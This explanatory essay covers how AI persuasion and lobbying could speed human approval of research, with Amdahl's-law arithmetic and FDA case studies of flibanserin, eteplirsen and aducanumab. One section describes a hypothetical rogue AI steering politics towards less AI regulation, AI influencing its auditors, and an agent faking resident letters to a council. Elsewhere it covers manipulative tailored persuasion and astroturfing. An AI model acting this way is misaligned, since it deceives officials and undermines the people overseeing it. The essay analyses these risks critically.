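# AI persuasion and lobbying as a way to speed up human approval

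## Why human approval could limit AI-driven research, and how AI could speed it up

Many projects in science and industry cannot go ahead until someone outside the project agrees. A hospital that wants to test a new drug needs consent from each patient, agreement from an ethics board and, in many countries, permission from a drug regulator. A company that wants to build a power station needs permits from local or national authorities. Each of these is an approval stage, a step that cannot proceed until a person or body with the authority to refuse, called the approver, has agreed.

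Artificial intelligence (AI) could shorten much of the work around these stages. Large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to produce text, already search the literature, write software and analyse data. If AI comes to do most of the research in a project, waiting for approval may take up most of the remaining time. The same models can also draft letters, answer objections and hold conversations, and recent experiments, including those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggest that they persuade people well. A developer with fast research and a slow regulator would then have a reason and a means to use AI to persuade the regulator, or the legislators and voters the regulator answers to.

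Such a developer might use persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or chooses by giving them reasons or information. It might lobby, which means making an organised attempt to influence a decision by officials or legislators. It might also slip into manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, although philosophers dispute the exact definition.

### Three kinds of approval

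Individual consent is approval a person gives on their own behalf. In medicine it takes the form of informed consent, in which a person who understands what the researchers propose voluntarily agrees to take part in research or treatment. One refusal removes one participant but does not stop a study. The delay comes from having to find enough people who agree.

Authorisation comes from an official body such as a drug regulator, an ethics board or a town council. Law or regulation usually sets the standard the body must apply, and often the procedure too. The procedure can include a public comment period, when anyone may send a written submission that an agency must accept, and usually consider, before it makes a rule. If the body refuses authorisation, the project can't go ahead anywhere in that body's jurisdiction.

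Public or political acceptance is only sometimes a formal step, as when voters decide a referendum or a legislature votes on a bill. More often, nobody asks the public directly. For example, residents who dislike a planned factory don't vote on its permit, but they can vote against the councillors who approve it at the next election. Much of public opinion's influence on a project therefore comes through the official body.

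A single drug can need several kinds of human approval. Patients consent to the trial, an ethics board and a regulator authorise it, and the regulator applies rules that a legislature wrote and can change.

### Amdahl's law and the growing cost of waiting

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues divided biomedical research into nine tasks and described one of them, "ethics approval & permits", as currently the most human-centred. Even in their most advanced scenario, where AI does expert-level research with little or no supervision, AI prepares the documents and predicts what the authorities will require, while people check the documents and give the final sign-off. They estimate that future AI could speed up physical tasks by as much as 25 times and cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times, compared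 with about twofold for 2025 systems, but that the need for human oversight, along with biology, infrastructure and access to data, may severely limit these gains. The eight senior researchers they interviewed doubted that AI would greatly accelerate the design and execution of experiments.

A rule from computing shows what happens to a process when some parts speed up and others do not. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up S as

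S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that someone manages to accelerate and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer engineers use the rule for programs that run partly on many processors at once and partly on one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) carries it over to AI-assisted work: AI agents take the place of the processors, and human thinking about the unfamiliar parts of a task becomes the remainder that more agents cannot shorten. An approval stage can fill the same place in the formula.

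Suppose a project takes eight years of research and two years of approval. If AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't change the approval time, the project takes 2.8 years instead of ten, which is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the research took no time at all, the approval would still take two years, so the project could be at most five times faster. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent on research.

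| Speed-up of research | Total time | Overall speed-up | Approval as share of total | Time saved by halving approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 times | 6 years | 1.7 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 3.6 | 71% | 36% |
| 100 times | 2.08 years | 4.8 | 96% | 48% |
| No limit | 2 years | 5 | 100% | 50% |

With research ten times faster, approval rises from 20% to 71% of the total time. Approval is then the bottleneck, so speeding up the other stages further saves little time.

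Halving the approval time saves one year in every row of the table, but the incentive to work on the approver grows as research gets faster, for two reasons. First, faster research leaves less research time to save. Once research is ten times faster, it takes only 0.8 years, so even eliminating that time would save less than halving the approval time. Second, a developer that runs projects one after another gains more from each year saved. Cutting a ten-year project to nine years raises the number of projects per decade by about a tenth, while cutting a 2.8-year project to 1.8 years raises it by more than half, from 3.6 to 5.6.

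The example is simpler than any real approval, and some of the simplifications matter. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer architecture, lists a fixed division between the two parts of the work among the formula's assumptions, but persuasion would aim to shorten the part that the formula treats as fixed. How much time it could save depends on how the two years of approval are spent. Suppose the file spends eighteen months in a queue or waiting for statutory notice periods to run out, and officials deliberate for six. Removing all of the officials' doubts would then save at most half a year out of 2.8 years, or 18%.

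The queue for approval may also grow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's, which says that people use extra processors to take on more problems in the same time, not only to finish the old ones sooner. Developers whose research costs less might likewise submit more applications. An agency already working at full capacity, with no new staff, would then approve no more projects per year, however fast the research became.

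The formula also doesn't cover refusals. Persuading an approver to reverse a refusal allows a whole project to go ahead, which was valuable long before anyone automated research.

Economists have a more flexible version of the same rule. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a "human-bottleneck bound", the research capacity that remains possible when computing power is unlimited but some tasks still need people. Let L stand for human labour, α for the automated share of tasks and σ for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, with σ below one. The bound is

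L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With 80% of tasks automated, the bound approaches five times L as σ approaches zero, which is the ceiling in the ten-year example. When σ is 0.5, the bound is 25 times L, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. For legal approval, σ seems to be close to zero, since no amount of extra laboratory work can replace a signature that the law requires. The model also assumes that all human labour can move to the remaining tasks, but a drug company cannot send its idle chemists to work for the regulator.

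### From bottleneck to persuasion

Two well-known texts on the pace of AI-driven progress include the idea that advanced AI would run up against human institutions and then find ways past them. One is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei asks what would limit AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, the laws of physics, and "constraints from humans". The last includes legal requirements on clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. He names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked but lost much of their impact to regulation or misplaced fear.

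Amodei writes that many things cannot be done without breaking laws, harming people or damaging society, and that an aligned AI (one whose aims fit those of the people it serves) would not want to do them. But he thinks limits that hold in the short run can give way later, as intelligence "routes around" them. For human constraints, he adds the condition "within ethical limits" and gives examples: AI could help improve the clinical trial system, help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary.

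None of these examples involves persuading an approver. Amodei comes closest when he discusses people who might opt out of AI's benefits, as some people now refuse vaccines. He rejects coercion and proposes improving people's scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help. He also observes that individuals eventually adopt most technologies, whereas the ones that stay blocked, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. If he is right, official and political approval will take longer to obtain than individual consent, and a developer in a hurry will have more to gain from speeding it up.

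His condition about ethical limits still allows a good deal of persuasion. Lobbying and writing persuasive letters to regulators are lawful in most democracies, so an AI system that refused to break any law could still do both on a very large scale.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Amodei in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Cowen sees human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints as more binding than Amodei does, so he expects slower progress. If he is right, developers have a stronger incentive to speed up approval, because the larger the share of a project's time that institutions take up, the more a developer gains by shortening it.

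Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI that can replace most human labour could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. Regulation is one of nine objections they consider. Governments could restrict very large training runs, forbid the use of AI in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision, or use intellectual property law to keep data away from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu call the supervision requirement an artificial bottleneck. They doubt that such rules would last for decades across much of the world, because they think the possible gains would discourage governments from imposing restrictions and create "powerful incentives for eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". They consider regulation of AI training and use unlikely to block explosive growth, though they do not rule it out.

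The historical example is England during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the country forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines. Workers left anyway, and smugglers took out machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the government had decided the bans were futile and repealed them. The case supports the claim that people get around restrictions when the gain is large, but it is weaker evidence about approval stages. Smugglers evaded the ban by carrying goods to places where it did not apply. A company that wants to sell a drug in a given country can't do the same, because it needs that country's permission.

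The work of Amodei and of Erdil and Besiroglu explains why human approval could be a bottleneck and why someone might want to speed it up, but doesn't spell out persuading approvers as the way to do so. Writers on persuasion and on AI safety discuss how that persuasion could work.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argue that AI will shift persuasive power towards those who have money, personal data and AI expertise. Political campaigns now need costly advertising and volunteers who knock on doors. A system that spoke to millions of people directly, in terms suited to each, could do without most of the volunteers and might change mass opinion quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that lobbying firms with the most capable AI could prevail over rivals with stronger cases. This should worry an approver most, because the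 outcome would then depend on who owned the better model. Barnett (2026), writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, counts the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI development. In *The Closing Window*, he notes that companies may use their own AI to sway the public towards continuing that development. He classes this influence as reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model, which he considers almost impossible to undo.

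The argument combines three claims from different fields: human approval will come to set the pace of AI-driven research, people waiting for approval will have a growing motive to hurry it, and AI will give them better means of persuasion. If the first claim is true, the second follows almost automatically. The other two depend on evidence about whether approval does set the pace and whether success in persuasion experiments carries over to decisions by regulators or councils.

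### The time a trial takes and the time its approval takes

Medicine is the usual example of a field where approval holds up progress, but people often confuse two sources of delay there. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take about one year once AI designed better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which seeks to make trials faster and cheaper, objected in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he had confused a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Better drugs would raise the success rate, which is now only about 10% for drugs that enter trials, but a trial that counts bone fractures would still have to wait for them to happen.

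A high chance of success has not brought speed or investment to trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the skeleton. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, and 83.7% of the large final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But these trials have to count broken bones, which are rare, so they enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

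Persuasion cannot shorten a clinical trial that has to wait for outcomes such as fractures. Even if an AI system convinced an official to approve a drug on the day the file arrived, the trial before it would have taken just as long. This weakens the argument considerably in medicine. Suppose that four of the eight research years in the earlier example are a trial of fixed length. If AI speeds up the other four tenfold, the project takes 6.4 years: 0.4 of research, four of trial and two of approval. Approval then takes up 31% of the total, and halving it saves 16%. If AI sped up all eight research years tenfold, those figures would be 71% and 36%.

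Evidence can sometimes shorten a trial, because researchers may stop early when interim results show an overwhelming benefit. Amodei cites the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. Teslo accepts that such cases occur but argues that they are not a general solution.

Changing the rules can also shorten a trial. A regulator can agree to accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. If it accepts bone density as a surrogate for fractures, for example, researchers don't have to wait for fractures to occur. According to Teslo, the effort to win acceptance for bone density took twelve years, held up more by scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory procedure than by a lack of science. Rules also determine how soon a trial can start. In the United States, a first trial in humans typically needs approval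 from an ethics board and an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast.

An applicant who persuades an official to approve one drug saves only review time, but persuading a regulator or legislature to change the requirements may also take years off the trial. If AI becomes good at winning approval, applicants may gain more by using it to change the rules than to argue for individual applications.

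### Five routes to a faster yes

An applicant can use AI to produce better evidence, argue its case better to the approver, persuade the public the approver answers to, get the rule changed, or fake support. Some of these routes deserve much more suspicion than others.

Providing better evidence is the least worrying way for AI to speed up approval. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes AI systems that could run the tests a regulation requires, compile the reports, watch for safety incidents and disclose them to regulators. Hebenstreit and colleagues find that AI is beginning to screen research proposals for ethical problems and check them against the rules. An approver who receives a complete and accurate file can decide sooner and with more knowledge. But if one company's AI both runs the tests and writes the report, the regulator needs some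 way to check both.

Better argument presents the same facts more effectively. Applicants already pay lawyers and consultants for this, and there is nothing improper in a clear summary or a good answer to an objection. The difficulty begins with tailored persuasion, in which the sender adapts messages to what is known about the recipient. For example, a planning officer might worry about water supplies. The applicant's AI system could notice this in her published decisions and send her a sound study of the local aquifer, which gives her a reason to approve the permit. It could also infer from her social media posts that she dislikes conflict, and word every message so that a refusal will feel like a quarrel. Both approaches might bring the permit forward by the same number of weeks, but the second bypasses her judgement.

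Where officials answer to voters, an applicant may find it easier to appeal to the voters first. Open campaigning is an ordinary part of democratic politics, and AI would make it cheaper. But according to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which deals with the United States and Britain, organisations can use automated persuasion on a large scale only if people accept the practice, are willing to engage with it, and don't lose trust in the organisation because of it. A developer whose chatbots annoyed residents could wait longer for a permit than one that hadn't contacted them at all.

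A rule change removes or shortens the approval stage for everyone who comes later. Examples include the Australian notification scheme and the new jurisdictions that Amodei imagines. The gain is large, but whoever pays for the lobbying campaign shares it with competitors. Teslo makes the same point about surrogate endpoints, which any company can use once a regulator has accepted them, no matter who funded the research. Having to share the gain has held back spending on rule changes, but it would matter less if AI made campaigns very cheap. Lawmakers can weigh such a campaign as they weigh any other, as long as it is open and its claims are true.

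Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. It works only by deceiving people, so it cannot be done honestly. Burtell and Woodside expect automation to make it much cheaper, since software could impersonate a whole crowd. They also warn that people tend to adjust their opinions to what they believe others think. A fake crowd may therefore attract real supporters. It also gives false evidence to an approver who relies on letters from citizens to learn what citizens want.

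Applicants can seek faster approval by methods ranging from presenting true evidence to inventing citizens, so much depends on how they behave. Speed and the use of AI are not in themselves grounds for suspicion. It is harder to say whether approval won through very skilful but truthful persuasion is still legitimate consent, and philosophers disagree about this.

### AI as a client's tool and AI acting on its own account

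In each of these routes, a person or company wants the approval and uses AI to get it. This client sets the aim, pays for the campaign and can be held accountable for it. The client's motive is to save time, so the calculation for the ten-year project applies directly.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers a rogue AI, one that pursues power for itself against its makers' wishes. Such a system would still depend on human industry for energy and hardware, so it would have its own reasons to influence what people permit. If it were very persuasive, it could push politics towards more data centres and less regulation of AI. It might first earn a person's trust, and later nudge them towards the option that served its plan when they had a decision to make. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds that AI systems with misaligned objectives could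 influence the people who audit them. According to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), researchers have acknowledged the threat that AI persuasion poses to human control but have not yet studied it systematically.

When an AI lobbies for a client, rules on lobbying, disclosure and fraud reach the client, who can be identified and has money to lose. Those rules don't reach a system that acts against its owner's wishes, so the developer has to notice and stop it. Amodei's assurance that an aligned AI would respect the law excludes such a rogue system by definition, and it barely addresses a well-behaved system whose client has asked it to win a permit by every lawful means.

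In practice, it may be hard to distinguish a company misusing AI from an AI pursuing its own goals. A company could tell an AI agent to obtain a permit by the spring and leave the method to the agent. If the agent then wrote to the council in the names of residents who did not exist, it would deceive the council even though the company had not chosen the fraud and the agent had no ambitions of its own.

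## Drug approvals won with the help of advocacy campaigns

Past campaigns by people can help us judge whether AI could win faster approval from a drug regulator. Between 2015 and 2021, the FDA approved three drugs after patients, advocacy groups or the manufacturer had pressed for approval, although regulators should decide on trial evidence and some of the FDA's own reviewers thought the evidence for each drug was too weak. The drugs were flibanserin, for low sexual desire in women; eteplirsen, for a muscle-wasting disease in boys; and aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease.

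In all three cases the FDA consulted an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who question the company, hear from the public and vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Advocacy might change the evidence for a drug, the standard the FDA applies to that evidence, or only how much attention the drug gets. A campaign that leads a company to run a better trial gives the FDA new information, while one that leads the FDA to accept evidence it had previously found insufficient does not.

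### Why the FDA refused flibanserin twice

The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim first developed flibanserin as an antidepressant. It failed against depression, but participants in one trial improved on a questionnaire about sexual experience. The company then studied it for hypoactive sexual desire disorder, a persistent lack of desire that causes distress. Most of the dates and votes below come from *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Review* (Dunn, Blair and colleagues, 2015), an internal FDA document.

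| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Boehringer Ingelheim applies for approval |
| June 2010 | Advisory committee votes 10 to 1 that the company has not shown the drug to be effective, and 11 to 0 that its risks outweigh its benefits |
| August 2010 | FDA refuses approval |
| February 2012 | Sprout Pharmaceuticals takes over the application |
| March 2013 | Sprout reapplies with a third large efficacy trial |
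| September 2013 | FDA refuses again |
| February 2014 | FDA rejects Sprout's formal appeal |
| June 2014 | The Even the Score campaign begins |
| February 2015 | Sprout applies for the third time |
| June 2015 | Two advisory committees, sitting together, vote 18 to 6 for approval with safety measures beyond the label |
| August 2015 | FDA approves the drug |

The FDA released its two letters refusing flibanserin in one file with Chang's *Clinical Memorandum* (2015). The 2010 refusal depended on how desire was measured. Two trials had counted satisfying sexual events and asked women to record their desire daily in an electronic diary. The count improved more on flibanserin than on placebo, but the diary scores did not. A separate questionnaire gave a better result for desire, but the FDA declined to rely on it in place of the measure the company had chosen in advance.

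The third trial used that questionnaire as a main measure and succeeded. In 2013 the FDA accepted that the drug had a consistent but modest effect. Women taking it had between 0.5 and 1 more satisfying sexual events a month than women on placebo, and their desire scores rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1.2 to 6.

The FDA weighed this against the drug's risks. Fatigue, sleepiness or sedation affected 21% of the women who took the drug, and some people fainted or had dangerously low blood pressure, especially when they combined it with alcohol or certain common medicines. In a study of the interaction with alcohol, four of 23 people who took flibanserin with the equivalent of two cans of beer needed help, such as smelling salts or lying flat. Only two of the study's 25 participants were women, although the company wanted to sell the drug only to women.

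In its 2013 letter, the FDA asked Sprout for a driving study and a plan to keep patients from combining the drug with alcohol. It also recommended looking for a group of women, perhaps those with more severe symptoms, in whom the drug would have a larger effect.

Sprout's third application for flibanserin (brand name Addyi) contained the driving study, which found no impairment the next day even at twice the normal dose. It also contained a study of how genetic differences affect the drug's breakdown in the body, more support for the questionnaires and a plan for managing risks. Sprout had not repeated the alcohol study in women, which still worried reviewers, according to FDAnews' *Addyi Sexual Desire Drug Received Dissent From Reviewers Before Approval*. The application also contained no new efficacy trial, so the FDA approved the drug in 2015 on much the same evidence of benefit that it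 had found insufficient in 2013.

### How Even the Score worked

Sprout hired a public-relations firm, which created the campaign, according to The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*, a critical account. The campaign engaged a former director of the FDA's Office of Women's Health and a former president of a women's research institute, both well known to women's groups, and it recruited and paid consumer organisations to pressure the FDA. Its public work included parodies of Viagra advertisements, a website, a petition and a joint letter to the FDA from 11 members of Congress, according to Type Investigations (2016).

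The campaign rarely mentioned Sprout's money. Some member groups told Type Investigations they thought they were supporting "sexual health equity" in general, not a particular drug, and a midwives' organisation later withdrew its support. The campaign therefore partly resembled astroturfing, although the organisations were real and many of their members may have agreed with the cause.

The campaign's central claim was that the FDA had approved 26 drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. The trade magazine MM&M reported at the launch that the 26th drug was a testosterone replacement. The count for women left out drugs that, according to Dunn and colleagues, the FDA had already approved for pain during sex after menopause. The campaign could truthfully have said that no approved drug treated low desire in women. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Official Calls Gender Bias Claims ‘Misleading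 And Inaccurate’* (2015) reported that, shortly before the June 2015 committee meeting, an FDA official described the accusations of gender bias as misleading and inaccurate.

### What the campaign changed

There is little sign that Even the Score changed the evidence. Researchers finished the third efficacy trial in February 2011, more than three years before the campaign began, and Sprout ran the driving study because the FDA had asked for one.

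The campaign got the FDA's attention. In October 2014 the agency held a public meeting on female sexual dysfunction, and the speakers included patients and experts associated with Even the Score. Eight women testified. *Ghost Managed Medicine* quotes an observer who said that six of them told personal stories ending in an emotional appeal for drugs. The advisory committee meeting the following June is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence, because the FDA had already recommended such a meeting in its 2013 refusal letter.

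The campaign seems most likely to have influenced the standard the FDA applied. The Hospitalist's *FDA sheds light on flibanserin approval* summarises the reasons FDA officials gave in a medical journal: convincing evidence of a modest effect, reassuring data on use in realistic conditions, and the absence of any other drug for the disorder. But there had been no other drug in 2010 or 2013 either, so its absence can help explain the change of mind only if the FDA had come to give it more weight. The campaign had been stressing this unmet need. Some committee members also said that the lack of a treatment had influenced their votes, according to BioCentury's *Addyi flibanserin regulatory update*.

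The safety measures are another possible explanation. The FDA required a boxed warning, further studies after approval, and certification for every doctor who prescribed the drug and every pharmacy that dispensed it. An official could reasonably have thought the benefit too small for an unrestricted drug but large enough for a restricted one. The committees also voted on different questions. In 2010, members had to say whether the drug's benefits and risks were acceptable. In 2015, they could choose approval with extra safety measures, and 18 did. The shift from 0 of 11 to 18 of 24 therefore overstates how much expert opinion had changed.

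It was unclear whether the safety measures would work. Three committee members, two of whom had voted for approval, later wrote that there was little evidence that most such programmes work, MM&M reported. FDA reviewers never agreed on whether to approve the drug. The agency's clinical reviewers recommended rejection, according to the physicians Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, whose criticism appears in Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis questions benefit of female libido drug*. The director of the division responsible for the drug recommended approval.

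Defenders of the decision place the turning point before the Even the Score campaign began. ISSWSH (2016), a professional society for women's sexual health, points to a January 2014 meeting between ten leaders of women's groups and senior FDA staff, including Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre. The society says the FDA acknowledged an unconscious gender bias at that meeting. If that was the turning point, the campaign wasn't responsible for it, but advocacy may still have been, since the women's groups had come to the meeting to argue for equal treatment.

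The FDA still rejected Sprout's appeal a few weeks after that meeting. In March 2014 the two sides discussed what Sprout should do next. Dunn and colleagues list the main items as the driving study, drug interactions and risk management, and don't include the search for women who would benefit more. The FDA may have become less demanding about efficacy by then, but Dunn and colleagues were writing a history of the safety programme and may have left the search out for that reason.

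After the favourable vote, Sprout argued against certifying doctors and pharmacies, and then asked the FDA to drop its formal instruction that patients taking the drug must not drink alcohol. The FDA refused both requests, but it did change its mind on a point of fact. The 2013 letter had stated that sedation accompanied 74% of injury reports among women on flibanserin and 37% among women on placebo. After further discussion with Sprout and a new analysis, Chang corrected the figures to 21% and 6%. An applicant who points out such a mistake is also persuading the regulator, in a way that helps the regulator.

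Opponents also testified. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Testimony Before the FDA’s Bone, Reproductive and Urologic Drugs Advisory Committee* that the evidence of harm had grown since the earlier refusals. But no company stood to earn a large sum if the FDA refused again.

Advocacy probably helped to tip a close judgement, but nobody can say whether the FDA would have refused a third time without it. The campaign also didn't save much time. Approval came almost six years after the first application, and the final review took only six months of that. If the campaign made a difference, it was by turning what would have been a third refusal into an approval.

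### What patients know that reviewers don't

A trial can estimate how many more satisfying sexual events a drug produces and how many people it causes to faint, but not whether the benefit is worth the risk. FDA reviewers admitted that they did not know the clinical significance of flibanserin's small effect, and Dunn and colleagues list determining what is meaningful to patients among the difficulties of developing such drugs. Women with the disorder have directly relevant knowledge. The Society for Women's Health Research (SWHR, 2015) welcomed the approval and recalled that patients and women's groups had told the FDA the year before that treatment was needed. Larkin, a physician and the scientific chair of Even the Score, argued that the agency had reviewed the data exhaustively and based its decision on science, not politics.

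The weakness of this defence is how the speakers came to be there. A woman who tells the FDA that she would accept a risk of fainting gives honest evidence about herself, but if a campaign found and prepared many of the speakers, their agreement reveals little about other patients. *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism* (2022), which uses flibanserin as its case study, argues that companies can capture programmes meant to bring citizens into research. *Sex, drugs, and rhetoric* (2018), based on attendance at the October 2014 meeting, describes persuasive strategies that advocates used on the FDA and the FDA then adopted.

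The trials were a less selective way to hear from patients, because they collected answers from everyone taking part, including women the drug didn't help, who had no reason to travel to a hearing. In one trial, 45% of women on flibanserin reported a meaningful benefit, compared with 35% on placebo. In another, the figures were 39% and 27%. According to NEJM Journal Watch, doctors would have to treat about ten women for one to benefit.

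### Eteplirsen: families, reviewers and a senior official

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Their muscles waste away, and most die young. Sarepta Therapeutics designed the drug eteplirsen to restore some dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with suitable mutations. The drug's main trial enrolled only 12 boys.

At the advisory committee meeting in April 2016, about 50 members of the public spoke, most of them families and others who wanted the drug approved. The committee nevertheless voted 7 to 6 that the data did not support accelerated approval. Accelerated approval allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, in this case dystrophin, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial.

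The FDA asked Sarepta for more dystrophin measurements. In 12 boys from another trial, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks. The agency's reviewers thought this increase was too small to predict any benefit. Woodcock disagreed and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed it, appealed to the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug in September 2016.

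Here the evidence did change slightly between the committee's vote and the decision, at the FDA's own request. The larger disagreement was over how much dystrophin was enough. Woodcock thought the agency should be flexible about rare, fatal diseases, as the families were also asking. It is hard to tell how much they influenced her and how much they supported a view she already held.

The argument from patients' knowledge is stronger for eteplirsen than for flibanserin. The drug had few known serious side effects and the boys faced early death, so their families could reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to none. The families also knew better than any reviewer what a few more months of walking would mean. But they could not see how quickly a boy on the drug would have declined without it, so their reports of slower decline could not replace a proper comparison group.

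### Aducanumab: close contact with the agency

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later that year it announced that fuller data from one trial showed slower decline among patients on the high dose, though the other trial had still failed. In November 2020 an advisory committee considered whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of its 11 members voted no, and one was uncertain.

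The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned. The agency used accelerated approval, on the ground that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, but it had not asked the committee to vote on that rationale.

The Alzheimer's Association, a large patient organisation, had campaigned for approval, but Biogen's dealings with the FDA drew more criticism. In December 2022 two committees of the House of Representatives reported that Biogen and FDA staff had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. Biogen and the FDA had also worked together on the briefing document for the advisory committee. The House investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities".

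No new trial appeared between the committee's vote and the approval. After its advisers objected, the FDA changed the basis for its decision from whether the drug slowed decline to whether it lowered amyloid enough to make a benefit likely. The law allows this under accelerated approval, and FDA officials cited the severity of the disease and the shortage of treatments. The case is poor evidence that public campaigning caused the change, because Biogen also had private access to the officials.

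### Doctors, insurers and patients can still refuse

FDA approval lets a company sell a drug. Someone must still pay for it, a doctor must prescribe it and a patient must agree to take it. Each can refuse, although their power to do so varies.

Aducanumab failed after approval. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for it, and some leading hospitals declined to give it to patients. Most people with Alzheimer's disease in the United States rely on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Medicare proposed restricting coverage and faced a campaign of its own, receiving about 10,000 public comments, many from people who wanted wider coverage. In April 2022 it decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved clinical trials, though it relaxed its proposal for similar drugs with stronger evidence. Few patients outside the trials could afford aducanumab, and in January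 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

Eteplirsen met less resistance. The insurer Anthem initially refused to cover it, but many others paid, and state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, must generally cover FDA-approved drugs. Sales reached about $155 million in 2017, when a typical patient's treatment was priced at around $300,000 a year. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. After a drug is approved, a payer can block it most easily when it covers most of the patients and the law lets it refuse.

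When flibanserin was approved, AP (2015) predicted that the strict safety measures would keep its sales far below Viagra's. KFF Health News' *Is It A Feminist Right To Want More Sex?* later reported that it had sold poorly. A critic quoted in the article blames the drug's weak effect. But the certification rules also made it harder to get, and the company that bought Sprout ran into serious financial trouble, so low sales do not show that patients tried the drug and rejected it.

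Poor sales also came too late to affect the original owners, who had agreed within 48 hours of the approval to sell Sprout to the drug company Valeant for about $1 billion. Valeant took the risk that doctors and patients would not want the drug. Someone who can sell a project as soon as the regulator approves it has a strong incentive to persuade the regulator, but little incentive to consider the people who must accept it later.

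Flibanserin remained approved despite disappointing sales, and in December 2025 the FDA extended the approval to women under 65 regardless of menopause, although Public Citizen had classed it as a drug that patients should not use. A review quoted by Skeptic argues that the precedent also helped bremelanotide, a competing drug for low desire with even weaker evidence of efficacy. If so, the campaign for flibanserin had some of the effect of a rule change, one of the five routes to faster approval, even though the FDA had not formally changed any rule.

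### The campaign work AI could do cheaply

People wrote the petitions, recruited the groups and prepared the testimony for these campaigns without AI. A language model could now do much of the writing for very little money, including the petition text, dozens of parody advertisements, a draft letter for members of Congress, and a different appeal for each organisation the campaign hoped to recruit. A midwives' association and a women's rights group could each receive an invitation written around its own mission. This would make recruitment cheaper. It would also make it easier to repeat what some members of Even the Score complained about, because each group could read about equity in its own terms and learn little about the drug or who was funding the campaign.

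AI could also help with the technical argument. The 2013 refusal letter contained more than a dozen requests and objections, ranging from questionnaire design to liver enzymes. A model could draft replies to all of them, plan the studies and search the data for errors like the one Chang corrected. But the driving study would still need human volunteers, and a model could not ensure favourable results.

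Other parts of the work depended on particular people. Even the Score hired women whose reputations mattered to the groups it wanted to recruit. Patients and parents spoke to officials in person, and Biogen's staff could contact FDA staff repeatedly. AI could help all of these people prepare, but it could not easily replace them. Their contacts with officials also most plausibly influenced the FDA, while there is little evidence that the petition or the parody advertisements changed any official's mind. Making the written part of a campaign almost free might therefore help a drug application less than the saving suggests, unless officials begin to treat the number of letters as a measure of public support.

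## Mass comments to regulators: net neutrality in 2017 and Southern California in 2025

Drug regulators decide mainly on trial results, even when people also send letters and give speeches. Many other regulators invite comments from anyone, and a campaign can submit thousands or even millions of them. This makes public comment an obvious target for astroturfing.

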